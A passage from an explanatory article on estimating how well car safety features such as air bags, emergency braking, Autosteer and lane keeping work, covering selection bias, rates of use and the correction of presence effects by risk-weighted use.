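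Estimates are also distorted because prevented crashes never enter a crash file. Suppose that without emergency braking a group of cars would have 100 rear-end crashes, 10 of them serious. With emergency braking, they have 48, 8 of them serious. The number of serious crashes has fallen by 20 percent, but their share of recorded crashes has risen from 10 to 17 percent. An analyst who had only the crash file could conclude that emergency braking makes crashes worse, even if the file recorded every activation correctly.

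How crashes enter a dataset can also undermine the use of control crashes. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues, 2016) examines responsibility analysis, which is closely related to quasi-induced exposure. Responsibility analysis compares drivers who were responsible for a crash with drivers who were involved but not responsible, and treats the second group as a sample of all drivers on the road.

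Dufournet and colleagues showed that in a file containing only severe crashes, the odds ratio for alcohol is not its causal effect, either for drivers in general or for the drivers in the file. Drunk drivers tend to go faster, and speed makes a crash more severe even when the other driver caused it. Blameless drunk drivers are therefore more likely to enter the file than blameless sober ones, so the control group no longer represents the driving population. A safeguard could cause the same problem if it changed the severity of the control crashes.

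### Deployed and undeployed air bags

Researchers can go wrong by treating an intervention as a measure of use. An air bag, for example, is normally active on every trip but intervenes, by deploying, only when its sensors detect a moderate or severe crash. Comparing deployed with undeployed air bags therefore means comparing bad crashes with milder ones.

Suppose that 1,000 cars without air bags crash. In 900 mild crashes 1 percent of the drivers die, and in 100 severe crashes 20 percent die, for a total of 29 deaths. If every car had an air bag that inflated only in the severe crashes and prevented a quarter of the deaths there, the total would fall to 24, a presence effect of 17 percent. But 15 percent of the drivers whose bags inflated would die, compared with 1 percent of those whose bags did not, so deployment would seem to make death much more likely. An undeployed bag would appear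 highly protective, because the overall death rate without air bags was 2.9 percent.

*An Evaluation of Airbags* (Finney, 2005), a master's thesis, shows a milder version of this pattern. Finney used an NHTSA sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. The regression had separate terms for having an air bag and for its deployment, and also included impact speed, direction, seat belt use and the occupant's characteristics. For an unbelted young male driver in a low-speed, non-frontal crash, the estimated risk of death was 1.88 percent without an air bag, 1.54 percent with an air bag that did not deploy and 2.00 percent with one that did.

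An undeployed bag thus appeared to cut the risk by 18 percent. Finney recognized that a bag that never inflates can't save anyone and took the result as a sign of confounding. The thesis suggests that people who paid extra for air bags may have been more safety-conscious, or richer and in better health. Those differences could explain why the undeployed bags looked protective, but not why the deployed bags looked worse. Crash severity could explain both. The model included impact speed, but only in broad bands, and a crash that sets off an air bag is likely to be more violent than one in the same band that doesn't.

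The better-known study from this work, Meyer and Finney's *Who Wants Airbags?*, compared occupants by whether they had an air bag available, not by whether it deployed. It concluded that air bags were killing more people than they saved. Meyer and Finney argued that earlier studies had found a benefit because those studies relied on NHTSA's file of fatal crashes. In their own sample, air bags appeared harmful overall but beneficial when they kept only the fatal crashes. In their view, the fatal-crash file hides the danger of air bags in low-speed crashes because it leaves out every low-speed crash in which nobody died.

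Selection bias is a reasonable concern, but a study can be designed to avoid it. *Association of First- and Second-Generation Air Bags with Front Occupant Death in Car Crashes* (Olson, Cummings and Rivara, 2006) compared drivers and front passengers in the same car. Many older cars had an air bag only for the driver, and both people were in the same crash at the same speed. The study counted an air bag as present whether or not it deployed, so the severity that triggers deployment could not bias the comparison.

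Matching also removes the need for data on crashes without deaths. Suppose 90 drivers with air bags and 100 front passengers without them die in a set of cars. If the two seats are otherwise equally dangerous, the risk ratio is 0.90. Adding a million cars in which both people survived would not change the ratio, because each car adds one person to each group. If an air bag kills someone in a low-speed crash, the file includes that crash because it was fatal.

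The study covered 128,208 occupants of 53,249 cars and adjusted for seat position, age, sex and seat belt use. For front-seat occupants, the original type of air bag was associated with a 10 percent lower risk of death (95 percent confidence interval, 6 to 14 percent). The reduction was 21 percent in frontal crashes and zero in others, as expected from a front air bag. Olson and colleagues also found that these bags raised the risk of death for children under six by 66 percent, so Meyer and Finney were right that air bags can kill. *Association of driver air bags with driver fatality* (Cummings, McKnight and colleagues, 2002), an earlier study with a similar design, found an 8 percent lower risk for drivers.

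Missing data weakened Meyer and Finney's result further. More than half of the eligible crash records were incomplete, and adding data could reverse the direction of the finding, although the new estimates were unreliable too. The matched studies are much stronger evidence. Their use of presence instead of activation also introduces little error in this case. Olson and colleagues had to exclude only 30 cars because the file listed an air bag as off, disabled or not replaced. If few bags are out of action, p is close to 1 and the presence effect is close to the activation effect. The two effects would be further apart for a feature that drivers routinely turn off.

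### Tesla's Autosteer

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect. NHTSA also reported that the rate of crashes that set off an air bag had dropped by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane.

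NHTSA based this on Tesla's data for 43,781 cars from model years 2014 to 2016. Some had Autosteer when they were sold, and others received it later in a software update. The agency divided air bag crashes by miles driven, before and after installation. According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles and were "not limited to actual Autopilot use", so the figure was an estimate of a presence effect.

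The mileage data were also defective, because for most of the cars they did not show the mileage at which Tesla had installed Autosteer. Quality Control Systems Corp. obtained the agency's spreadsheet by suing under the Freedom of Information Act and analyzed it in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The totals were 86 air bag crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it, or 1.33 and 0.81 crashes per million miles, a fall of 39 percent.

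| Odometer data around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Earlier and later readings, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Later reading only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading, treated as installed from new | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
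| Other | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | Under 0.1 |

In the two groups without an earlier reading, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before installation but no miles, which inflated the "before" rate and exaggerated the later fall. The cars with a gap between readings drove about 58 million miles during that gap, which NHTSA assigned to neither period. By NHTSA's method, the crash rate for these cars fell by 55 percent. If all the missing miles came before installation, the rate rose by 60 percent, and if they all came after, it fell by 77 percent. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gaps were concentrated in cars with few recorded miles before installation, which suggests that NHTSA had missed more driving from the earlier period.

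Among the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, the crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This doesn't establish that Autosteer caused crashes, because these cars are only 13 percent of the total and the company said it could not judge whether even their data were trustworthy. The selection of cars also favors a rise. A car wrecked before the update never received Autosteer, so its crash is missing from the "before" count, while wrecks after the update are included. Other safety features could have raised the "before" rate instead, since some of those miles were driven before Tesla added automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.

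The reanalysis focuses on the missing mileage and quotes the footnote about use without discussing it. The technology site Hackaday pointed out in its account of the dispute that the data could at best give a crash rate for cars with Autosteer installed, because Tesla had not released the number of miles driven with it on.

The formula D = pE gives another reason to doubt the 40 percent figure. Even if Autosteer prevented every air bag crash while it was on, it would have had to be on for at least 39 percent of the risk of such crashes to cut the total by 39 percent. Tesla's manual told drivers to use it only on highways and limited-access roads, where crashes are relatively rare. According to Quality Control Systems Corp., NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory" by May 2018. The finding does not show whether Autosteer increased or reduced crashes.

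### Partial automation on highways and slow roads

Partial driving automation, such as Autopilot, steers the car and controls its speed and following distance while the driver remains responsible. Two earlier studies by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which Cicchino summarizes, found that adding such a system to Nissan and BMW cars did not reduce insurance claims more than other driver assistance features already had. But the institute could not limit those studies to the crashes and roads for which the systems were designed. Relevant crashes on interstates made up 6 percent of all police-reported crashes in 2021. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate driving, it could prevent at most 3 percent of all police-reported crashes, and an even smaller share of insurance claims.

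Cicchino therefore looked only at rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access highways. The study used police reports from 17 states and odometer readings for model year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. It compared cars that had partial automation with cars that had only emergency braking or lane keeping, adjusting for driver age and sex, state and model year. It left out rear-end crashes for the BMWs because BMWs with adaptive cruise control or partial automation also had more capable emergency braking.

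The study then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation there, and the Nissan system could steer at those speeds only when following another vehicle. If partial automation caused the drop in highway crashes, the drop should largely disappear on these slower roads. The table shows the percentage reduction associated with adding partial automation, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

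| Cars and crashes | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | 26 (0 to 45) | 43 (20 to 59) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | 25 (0 to 44) | 31 (7 to 49) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11 (−17 to 32) | Not significant |

The Nissan system would have looked like a success if only highways had been considered. The reductions on slow roads were at least as large, which suggests that something else about these cars or their owners was responsible. Headlights are one possible explanation, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated some Rogues' headlights poor and others' better, and the data did not show which car had which. The difference in lane-departure crashes on highways was larger in the dark than in daylight, as would be expected if the cars with the system had better headlights. The people who chose to pay for the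 system may also have driven differently.

The slow-road check is also limited, because the odometer readings gave each car's total mileage without dividing it by type of road. If owners of Rogues with partial automation did more of their driving on highways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they spent less time there. The same pattern would hide some of the system's benefit on highways. The check makes it hard to credit the system with the 26 percent reduction, but it can't show that the system had no effect.

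Neither the vehicle data nor the police reports showed how often drivers used the system or whether it was on at the time of a crash. Cicchino cites a field study in which drivers used Volvo's comparable system for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their highway miles, depending on the version. Suppose the Rogue and BMW systems were on during driving that carried 20 percent of the highway crash risk. Even if the Rogue system had prevented every rear-end crash while it was on, the presence effect would have been 20 percent, less than the 26 percent in the table. For the BMWs, an activation effect of 40 percent would have produced a presence effect of only 8 percent, well within the study's confidence interval. The BMW result is therefore compatible with a system that does nothing and with one that prevents 40 percent of lane-departure crashes while it is on.

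## Finding out how often a feature is switched on

The BMW and Nissan results would be easier to interpret if we knew how much of the time those owners had partial automation on. When crash data lack that information, analysts have to get it from other sources. Some of these cover everyday driving and others cover cars that crashed, and their figures for the same feature can be quite different.

### Cars in for service

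The simplest method is to look at the settings of parked cars. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), observers checked 2,384 cars that owners had brought to ten dealerships around Washington, DC, between August and October 2023. The cars were from six makes and model years 2017 to 2023. Observers recorded only features that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car, because they could learn little about the driver's choice from a feature that resets itself.

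Lane departure warning or lane keeping was on in 87 percent of the cars, compared with 51 percent in the institute's 2016 inspections. Part of the rise comes from the mix of makes. Mazda and Volvo made up 60 percent of the 2023 sample because observers spent longer at their dealers, and those makes had rates of 99 and 93 percent. The other four makes ranged from 56 percent for Kia to 78 percent for Ford. If each make counted equally, the average would be 77 percent. But use of lane keeping also rose within Ford, Honda and Volvo, so the mix can't explain the whole change.

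Design probably explains much of the rest. Early lane warnings usually beeped, and drivers found them annoying. Most of the six makes now vibrate the steering wheel instead or offer that as an option, and the two that still relied mainly on beeps, Hyundai and Kia, had the lowest rates. In about half the cars, drivers had to go through a settings menu to turn the system off, while older designs had a button. After adjustment for make, age, mileage and other factors, systems that were turned off through a menu were 15 percent more likely to be on.

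A single "on" rate can combine different settings. Some lane function was on in 78 percent of the Fords, but in 42 percent the system only warned the driver, and in 35 percent steering correction was on. An analyst studying steering correction who used the 78 percent figure would put its use at more than twice the true rate.

Emergency braking was on in 93 percent of the 293 cars whose drivers could turn it off for good. About a third of these cars were Ford F-150 pickups, which have an off setting partly because owners may mount a snow plow on the front, and 14 percent of those pickups had it off. Most newer cars from these makes either have no off setting or turn the braking back on at every start, so the rate across all cars is probably above 93 percent. The institute's news release, *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), gives 96 percent for front crash prevention,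 but that figure includes cars that would warn the driver without braking.

An inspection shows the setting at only one moment, and a driver may change it from trip to trip. Some of the Mazdas had a button that turns off several assistance features until the next start, but the observers recorded only the lasting setting. The sample excludes owners who use independent garages, and people around Washington have more education and higher incomes than the national average.

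A high or low rate may also reflect the factory setting. A 2017 Mazda manual lists "off" as the default setting for the speeding alert, and the audible version was on in only 2 percent of the Mazdas that had it. In the few Hyundais and Kias that offered one, the rate was over 80 percent.

### Asking owners

Klingegård and Larsson, in *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, report a survey that the insurer Folksam ran in March 2021, with 1,822 complete responses. Of the 636 people who had lane keeping in their current car, 461 said they used it, and 57 percent of those users said they used it often or always. The share falls to 41 percent if the 175 people who had the feature but did not use it are included.

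Of 1,214 owners, 1,163 (96 percent) said they used emergency braking. That answer is hard to interpret because the feature does nothing noticeable on almost every trip. When Folksam asked about braking for pedestrians and cyclists, 11 percent of respondents were unsure whether their car had it.

Folksam recruited its respondents through a Facebook advertisement asking for help with research on driver support systems, which would tend to attract people interested in the technology. More than 80 percent of the users whose answers Klingegård and Larsson analyzed were men, and most described themselves as early adopters. An answer of "often" also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of miles. But owners can say where they use a feature, which an inspection can't show. Among lane-keeping users, 88 percent felt comfortable using it on highways and 26 percent on curvy roads.

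### Data sent from the car

When cars transmit their settings, researchers don't have to rely on memory or a single inspection. In *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016) used OnStar, General Motors' wireless service, to collect data for about a year. The University of Michigan and General Motors ran the study together, and 1,958 owners of 2013 Chevrolets and Cadillacs agreed to take part.

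Lane departure warning was off for 38 percent of driving time in Cadillacs whose drivers had chosen a vibrating seat as the alert, and for 71 percent in the Chevrolet Equinox, which could only beep. The forward collision alert, which warned but did not brake, was off for 6 percent of the time in those Cadillacs and 17 percent in the Equinox. Cadillac and Chevrolet buyers may differ in other ways, so the type of alert may not account for the whole gap.

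How often each feature alerted drivers could plausibly explain the difference between the two. When the lane warning was on, it gave a median of 37 alerts per 100 miles. At its earliest and most popular setting, the forward system gave about one alert per 100 miles for an imminent collision, plus eight for following too closely.

The share of time with the lane warning off rose until the cars had covered about 10,000 miles, roughly a year of driving, and then leveled off. A survey or inspection of nearly new cars would therefore overstate how often drivers keep the warning on in the long run.

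*Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018), a second study by the same team, covered emergency braking. It followed 1,021 Cadillacs from model year 2015 over 11.9 million miles. The full setting, with alerts and braking, was on for 96.4 percent of driving time. Drivers chose alerts with very limited braking for 1.9 percent and turned everything off for 1.7 percent. The full setting was the factory default, and 94 percent of the cars showed no change of setting during the study.

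Few drivers had much reason to change the setting, because the braking functions intervened about once per 10,000 miles, and 44 percent of the cars had no intervention all year. So few drivers had the system off that the researchers had no control group.

Both samples were OnStar subscribers who had agreed to share data, and the main drivers in the second were 58 years old on average. The cars are now more than a decade old, and many makers have since replaced the beeping lane alert. The 2023 inspections are a better guide to current designs, but they count cars instead of driving time.

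### Event data recorders

An event data recorder stores what a car was doing in the seconds around a crash. If it also stores the state of the safety features, investigators can learn whether a feature was on during the crash. Honda began adding this information with model year 2016. Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt, in *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, examined recorders from 150 Hondas in an NHTSA sample of crashes from 2017 to 2021 that required towing. Emergency braking was on in 149 of the cars, and the lane system was on in 73, or 49 percent.

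The lane system was on in 75 percent of the Hondas at dealerships in 2023. The lower rate in crashes could mean that the system prevents some of them, or that careless drivers are more likely to turn it off. Older cars among those that crashed could also lower the rate, since only about a third of Hondas had lane departure warning on in an earlier dealership survey that Wiacek and colleagues cite.

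Even a perfectly representative set of crashes would not show how often drivers use a feature in ordinary driving. In the earlier example, a lane-keeping system was on for half the crash risk and prevented 40 percent of the crashes that would have happened while it was on. Of the original 100 crashes, 80 remained, and the system was on in 30 of them, or 38 percent. The better a feature works, the less often investigators will find it on in the crashes it should prevent. The distortion should be smaller in the Honda sample, which included every type of crash.

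Most manufacturers' recorders are less informative than Honda's. *NHTSA Crash Investigation Sampling System Event Data Recorder Data Element Benchmarking Study* (Wiacek, Firey and colleagues, 2025) compared recorder reports from 15 manufacturers for model years 2022 to 2024. Eight manufacturers reported the status of adaptive cruise control, seven reported it for emergency braking, and only two for lane departure warning. Federal rules standardize recorders but do not require them to record the status of any of these features.

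Newer cars do not guarantee better data. The report from a 2022 Toyota Tundra included driver assistance data, while the one from a 2024 Toyota RAV4 did not. Manufacturers also use different names for similar fields, so their records are difficult to pool. Some cars may store more data in other modules, but investigators need the manufacturer's own tools to read it.

The table collects the main rates. Each row measures something slightly different, as the second column shows.

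| Source | Measure | Front systems on | Lane systems on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's 2016 inspections | Share of cars | 93% | 51% |
| Cox and colleagues, 2023 inspections | Share of cars | 93%, braking | 87% |
| Klingegård and Larsson, 2021 survey | Share of owners who say they use it | 96%, braking | 72%, lane keeping |
| Flannagan and colleagues, 2013 models | Share of driving time | 94% with vibrating seat, 83% in the Equinox, alert only | 62% with vibrating seat, 29% in the Equinox |
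| Flannagan and colleagues, 2015 models | Share of driving time | 96%, braking | Not studied |
| Wiacek and colleagues, crashed Hondas | Share of crashed cars | 99%, braking | 49% |

In all the sources, nearly everyone leaves emergency braking on. Use of lane systems varies widely by make, year and type of alert. PARTS thought that low use had probably weakened its lane results, and the older figures support that. But the crashes it studied happened from 2016 to 2023, when use was rising, so no single rate fits the whole sample.

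### Police forms and the standing order

Police forms with a field for automation have produced little usable information. Goodall (2024), in *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates*, examined records from Texas, where police note each vehicle's level of automation. Between March 2023 and July 2024, they recorded some automation in 4,645 vehicles, only 0.23 percent of those in crashes, and the level was unknown in 48 percent of these entries. Goodall estimates that 16 percent of vehicles in the United States had adaptive cruise control in 2022, so Texas officers probably missed most of the automation.

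Pennsylvania's form has a different problem, because it defines partial automation as driver assistance functions "available at the time of the crash". An officer could correctly tick that box for a car whose driver had turned all of those functions off. An analyst might easily take the entry to mean that the functions were on, when it shows only that the car had them.

NHTSA gets some activation data directly from companies. Since 2021, it has required named manufacturers and operators, under a standing order, to report certain crashes involving self-driving systems or partial automation ("Level 2 driver assistance"). The order does not cover cars that have only emergency braking or lane departure warning.

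The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA said it would keep the order in its present form and planned to turn it into a regulation.

A company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system within five days of learning of it if the crash meets two conditions. The system must have been engaged at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before, and the crash must have killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving vehicles, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and companies report many less serious crashes monthly.

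An earlier version of the order also covered Level 2 crashes that met only the towing criterion. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticized the change and argued that NHTSA should strengthen the program.

The 30-second window includes crashes where the system disengaged at the last moment, but it can also include crashes in which the system played little part. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds. If a driver turned the system off before an exit ramp and hit a barrier 25 seconds later, the crash would still appear in the file.

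These reports can't provide a rate of use, because the order covers only crashes with the system recently engaged. The file has no matching crashes with the system off and no count of miles driven. A company whose cars transmit crash data will probably learn of more crashes than one that relies on complaints and lawsuits. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, and it is better suited to that than to estimating effectiveness.

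### From a setting to a share of the risk

A feature can be on but unable to work. In one crash that Wiacek and colleagues describe, a 2019 Honda Accord ran off a curve and hit a tree. The recorder showed the lane system as "on", with no warning and no steering correction. The road had no lane markings, and five seconds before impact the car was going 34 miles per hour, below the system's minimum of about 45. The driver was also braking and steering, either of which would keep the system from acting.

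In another case, a 2020 Honda Civic traveling at 67 miles per hour hit a stopped car. Its emergency braking system was on but did not warn the driver or brake, possibly because it responds to stationary vehicles only at speeds up to about 62 miles per hour.

How often this happens depends on whether one counts driving time or the drivers ever affected. In the 2013 General Motors cars, bad weather and poor visibility made the systems unavailable for well under 1 percent of driving time. But 48 percent of Swedish lane-keeping users said that weather had at some point kept them from using the system when they wanted to, and 45 percent said the same of glare. Dirty sensors affected 13 percent of them, compared with 45 percent of adaptive cruise control users. Both can be true because a problem that takes up very little driving time can still affect many people at least once. Brief periods of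 snow or glare may still account for much of the risk.

A feature is activated in the strict sense only when it is both switched on and able to work. An analyst who knows only the setting can still use it, provided that p and E use the same definition of activation. Suppose a feature is switched on for 80 percent of the risk but can work during only half of that, and prevents 50 percent of crashes when it can work. The presence effect is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Multiplying 80 percent by 50 percent would give 40 percent, twice the true figure, because the 50 percent applies only when the feature can work.

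The share of cars with a feature on can also differ from the share of miles driven with it on. In the 2013 General Motors cars, drivers whose monthly mileage was one standard deviation above average had over 40 percent greater odds of turning the lane warning off. Suppose that 80 of 100 cars have a feature on and cover 10,000 miles each, while the 20 with it off cover 15,000 each. An inspection would give a rate of 80 percent, but the feature is on for only 73 percent of the miles.

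Even an exact share of miles can be far from the risk-weighted use, p, when drivers use a feature mainly on safe roads, as in this invented example for a lane-keeping system:

| Road | Miles (millions) | Share of miles with system on | Crashes expected without it | Of those, in miles with it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 70 | 90% | 70 | 63 |
| Winding rural roads | 30 | 30% | 180 | 54 |
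| Total | 100 | 72% | 250 | 117 |

The system is on for 72 percent of the miles but for only 117 of the 250 expected crashes, so p is 47 percent. If it prevents 40 percent of crashes while on, the presence effect is 19 percent. Using the share of miles instead of p would give 29 percent. The calculation also assumes that, within each type of road, drivers are no more likely to turn off the system on riskier stretches.

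The 2013 General Motors cars offer a rough check from real driving, because they recorded when the lane warning would have sounded even while it was off. The median rate was 37 alerts per 100 miles with the warning on and 48 would-be alerts per 100 miles with it off. According to Goodall's summary of the study, the warning was on for about half of driving time. If the miles also divided about evenly, roughly 44 percent of all alerts, including those that never sounded, occurred while it was on.

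If alerts are a fair measure of risk, that would put risk-weighted use somewhat below the rate of use. But alerts may not be a fair measure, because a deliberate lane change without a turn signal also triggers one. Drivers may also have learned from the warning to signal or to stay in their lanes, which would reduce the number of alerts while it was on and make 44 percent an underestimate.

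## Correcting the estimate with a known rate of use

The activation effect of a feature, E, equals its presence effect, D, divided by its risk-weighted use, p, because D = pE. If cars with lane keeping have 20 percent fewer road departures, and drivers have the system on for half of the risk, the system prevents 40 percent of the crashes that would otherwise happen while it is on. If investigators know the state of the feature only for cars that crashed, they can use a formula from vaccine research. Both formulas require p, but usage studies nearly always report a share of cars or of driving time instead.

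### Job training and no-shows

The division comes from research on social programs. *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (Bloom, 1984) dealt with people who get a place in a program but never take part. Suppose an experiment offers job training to 1,000 people, picked at random, and withholds it from another 1,000. A year later, members of the first group earn $300 more on average, although only 60 percent of them attended.

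Bloom's approach compares the two original groups and assumes that the offer does nothing for people who ignore it. The whole $300 difference then comes from the 60 percent who attended, so they gained an average of $300/0.6, or $500. Comparing attendees with everyone else would be misleading, because attendees may be more motivated.

For cars, having the feature corresponds to the offer, and switching it on corresponds to attending. The calculation compares equipped cars with unequipped cars rather than drivers who use the feature with drivers who don't, so it avoids the bias that arises when careful drivers are the ones who keep the feature on.

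Economists call the offer an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who receives a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Joshua Angrist, for example, used the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War to study how military service affected later earnings. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, working paper 1993, journal article 1996) sets out the conditions under which such a calculation measures a causal effect.

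The corrected estimate is the average effect for only those people whose treatment the instrument changes, which Imbens and Angrist (1994) named the local average treatment effect. For lane keeping, it is the effect during the driving that owners now do with the system on. It doesn't measure what would happen if the system also stayed on during the rest of their driving.

This limit matters for forecasts. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported that far more drivers were leaving lane systems on. Its president, David Harkey, said this should bring larger reductions in crashes. Suppose risk-weighted use rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the system has been preventing 40 percent of crashes while on. If it works equally well in the added driving, the presence effect rises from 20 to 36 percent. If it prevents only 10 percent of crashes in the added driving, perhaps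 because those drivers had turned it off on roads with worn lane markings, the presence effect rises to only 24 percent.

### Lane keeping and fatal road departures

*Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes* (Scharber, 2024) reports a presence effect that can be corrected with a known rate of use. This NHTSA study used the national file of fatal crashes for 2016 to 2022 to compare cars that ran off the road with cars hit from behind, on dry or wet roads with speed limits of at least 40 miles per hour. Scharber kept only models on which lane keeping was either standard or unavailable, which left 3,509 vehicles. After adjustment, models with lane keeping were 24 percent less likely to be in a fatal road departure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 42 percent.

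Scharber points out that 24 percent is the effect of having the system, and that dividing it by the current rate of use gives the effect of having it on. The study doesn't publish the result, but it cites the institute's 2016 dealership inspections, in which lane keeping was on in 55 percent of the 358 cars that had it. Dividing 24 percent by 0.55 gives an activation effect of 44 percent.

This is a two-sample estimate, because D comes from crash files and p from a separate study of use. Both contain sampling error. The standard error of an estimate measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another. If the two samples are independent, the standard errors combine approximately like this:

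(SE of E / E)² = (SE of D / D)² + (SE of p / p)²

The standard error of Scharber's estimate is about 10 percentage points, or 42 percent of the estimate. The standard error of the rate of use is 2.6 points, or 5 percent of the rate. The square root of the sum of the squares of these two percentages is again 42 percent, so the usage study adds almost nothing to the sampling error. *The Green Jobs and Health Care Impact Evaluation* (2017), a paper for the US Department of Labor, compares Bloom's correction with two other ways to calculate the standard error, instrumental variables and the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. The choice of method would matter little here because the crash estimate is so imprecise.

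Dividing both ends of Scharber's interval by 0.55 gives a range of 4 to 76 percent, so lane keeping that is switched on could prevent anywhere from very few fatal road departures to about three in four.

That range still assumes that 55 percent is the right rate. The table shows how the answer changes with other rates.

| Assumed risk-weighted use | Where the rate comes from | Activation effect | Range from the crash data |
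|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Invented, for drivers who turn the system off on riskier roads | 60% | 5 to 105% |
| 55% | 2016 inspections, all makes | 44% | 4 to 76% |
| 74% | 2016 inspections, Toyota and Lexus | 32% | 3 to 57% |
| 87% | 2023 inspections, all makes, any lane function | 28% | 2 to 48% |

A rate above 55 percent is plausible because Toyotas made up about 19 percent of Scharber's sample, more than any other make, and the crashes happened during years when use was rising.

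A presence effect of 42 percent and a risk-weighted use of 40 percent can't both be right, because dividing the first by the second gives an activation effect of 105 percent, and no feature can prevent more than 100 percent of crashes. In general, the risk-weighted use p can't be smaller than the presence effect D. This check can also catch mistakes in the rate of use. Goodall reports that the 2016 inspections found lane departure prevention on in 8 percent of cars, while Scharber gives 55 percent for the same inspections. Dividing Scharber's presence effect of 24 percent by 0.08 would give an activation effect of 300 percent, so the 8 percent is presumably a mistake.

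An inconclusive result stays inconclusive after dividing by a fixed rate, because an interval that includes zero will still include it. The correction also can't explain why Scharber's estimate is so much larger than that of a 2022 PARTS study, which found that lane keeping with a warning reduced road departures of all severities by 8 percent. If the activation effect were 44 percent in both studies, the system would have been on for only 18 percent of the risk that drivers in the PARTS data faced. Lane keeping may work better against fatal crashes than against minor ones, or at least one of the estimates may be biased.

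### Testing the assumptions against cars

The division is valid only if the safeguard's presence is as good as random after adjusting for other differences. Scharber's design helps, since nobody in the sample could choose lane keeping as an option on an otherwise identical car. But buyers still chose the model. Among the cars hit from behind, women drove 52 percent of those with lane keeping and 42 percent of those without it. Pickups were 15 percent of the cars without the system and less than 1 percent of those with it.

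The regression adjusted for the driver's sex and for differences between models, but other factors, such as better headlights on newer versions, may still have contributed to the measured effect. Dividing by the rate of use magnifies any such error. If headlights account for 5 of the 24 percentage points, the presence effect of lane keeping is 19 percent and the activation effect is 35 percent, so an error of 5 points in the presence effect becomes an error of 9 points in the activation effect.

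The correction also assumes that a car with the feature turned off is no safer than a car without it. This assumption can fail if lane keeping comes in a bundle, because the other features stay on when lane keeping is turned off. Most of Scharber's cars with lane keeping also had emergency braking, which might slow a car before it hits a tree. To check this, Scharber studied cars that had emergency braking but not lane keeping and found 4 percent fewer fatal road departures, with an interval from 41 percent fewer to 56 percent more.

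If the 4 percent estimate for emergency braking is correct, removing that effect lowers the presence effect of lane keeping from 24 to 21 percent and the activation effect to 39 percent. But the interval around the 4 percent is wide enough that emergency braking could account for the entire 24 percent. Some of the cars may also have had lane centering, which Scharber's equipment data did not cover.

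Drivers' habits can violate the same assumption. Someone who drives with a lane warning for a year may learn to signal before changing lanes, then turn the warning off and keep signaling. The crashes this prevents count toward D, but the miles driven with the warning off don't count toward p, so the division overstates the warning's effect. If drivers instead become less attentive and stay that way after turning the warning off, the division understates its effect.

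The correction requires that no car in the unequipped group has the feature. This is usually true, since a driver can't switch on equipment that isn't there, but some cars may be mislabeled. The requirement was less true of the draft lottery, because some men volunteered. Suppose lane keeping prevents 40 percent of crashes while on and is on for half the crash risk, but a fifth of the cars listed as unequipped have it. If each group would have had 100 crashes without lane keeping, the equipped group has 80 and the group listed as unequipped has 96. The presence effect then appears to be 17 percent instead of 20, and dividing by 0.5 gives 33 percent instead of 40.

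Scharber avoided most of this error by dropping models on which lane keeping was optional, which removed 42 percent of the vehicles. The opposite mislabeling can also occur, as in the Texas study by Maheshri and colleagues, where some vehicles counted as having the package belonged to buyers who had declined it. For such data, p has to be the share of risk with the feature on among all the vehicles listed as having it, including those that don't.

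Finally, the usage study has to describe the same kind of driving as the crash data. The inspections took place around Washington, DC, while the fatal crashes came from the whole country. Alcohol is an even larger mismatch. In Scharber's sample, drinking drivers accounted for 38 percent of the fatal road departures by cars with lane keeping, but only 3 percent of the control crashes. The correct p therefore depends heavily on whether people who drive drunk leave lane keeping on, which can't be determined by inspecting cars that owners have brought in for service.

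### Warning and steering in the same make

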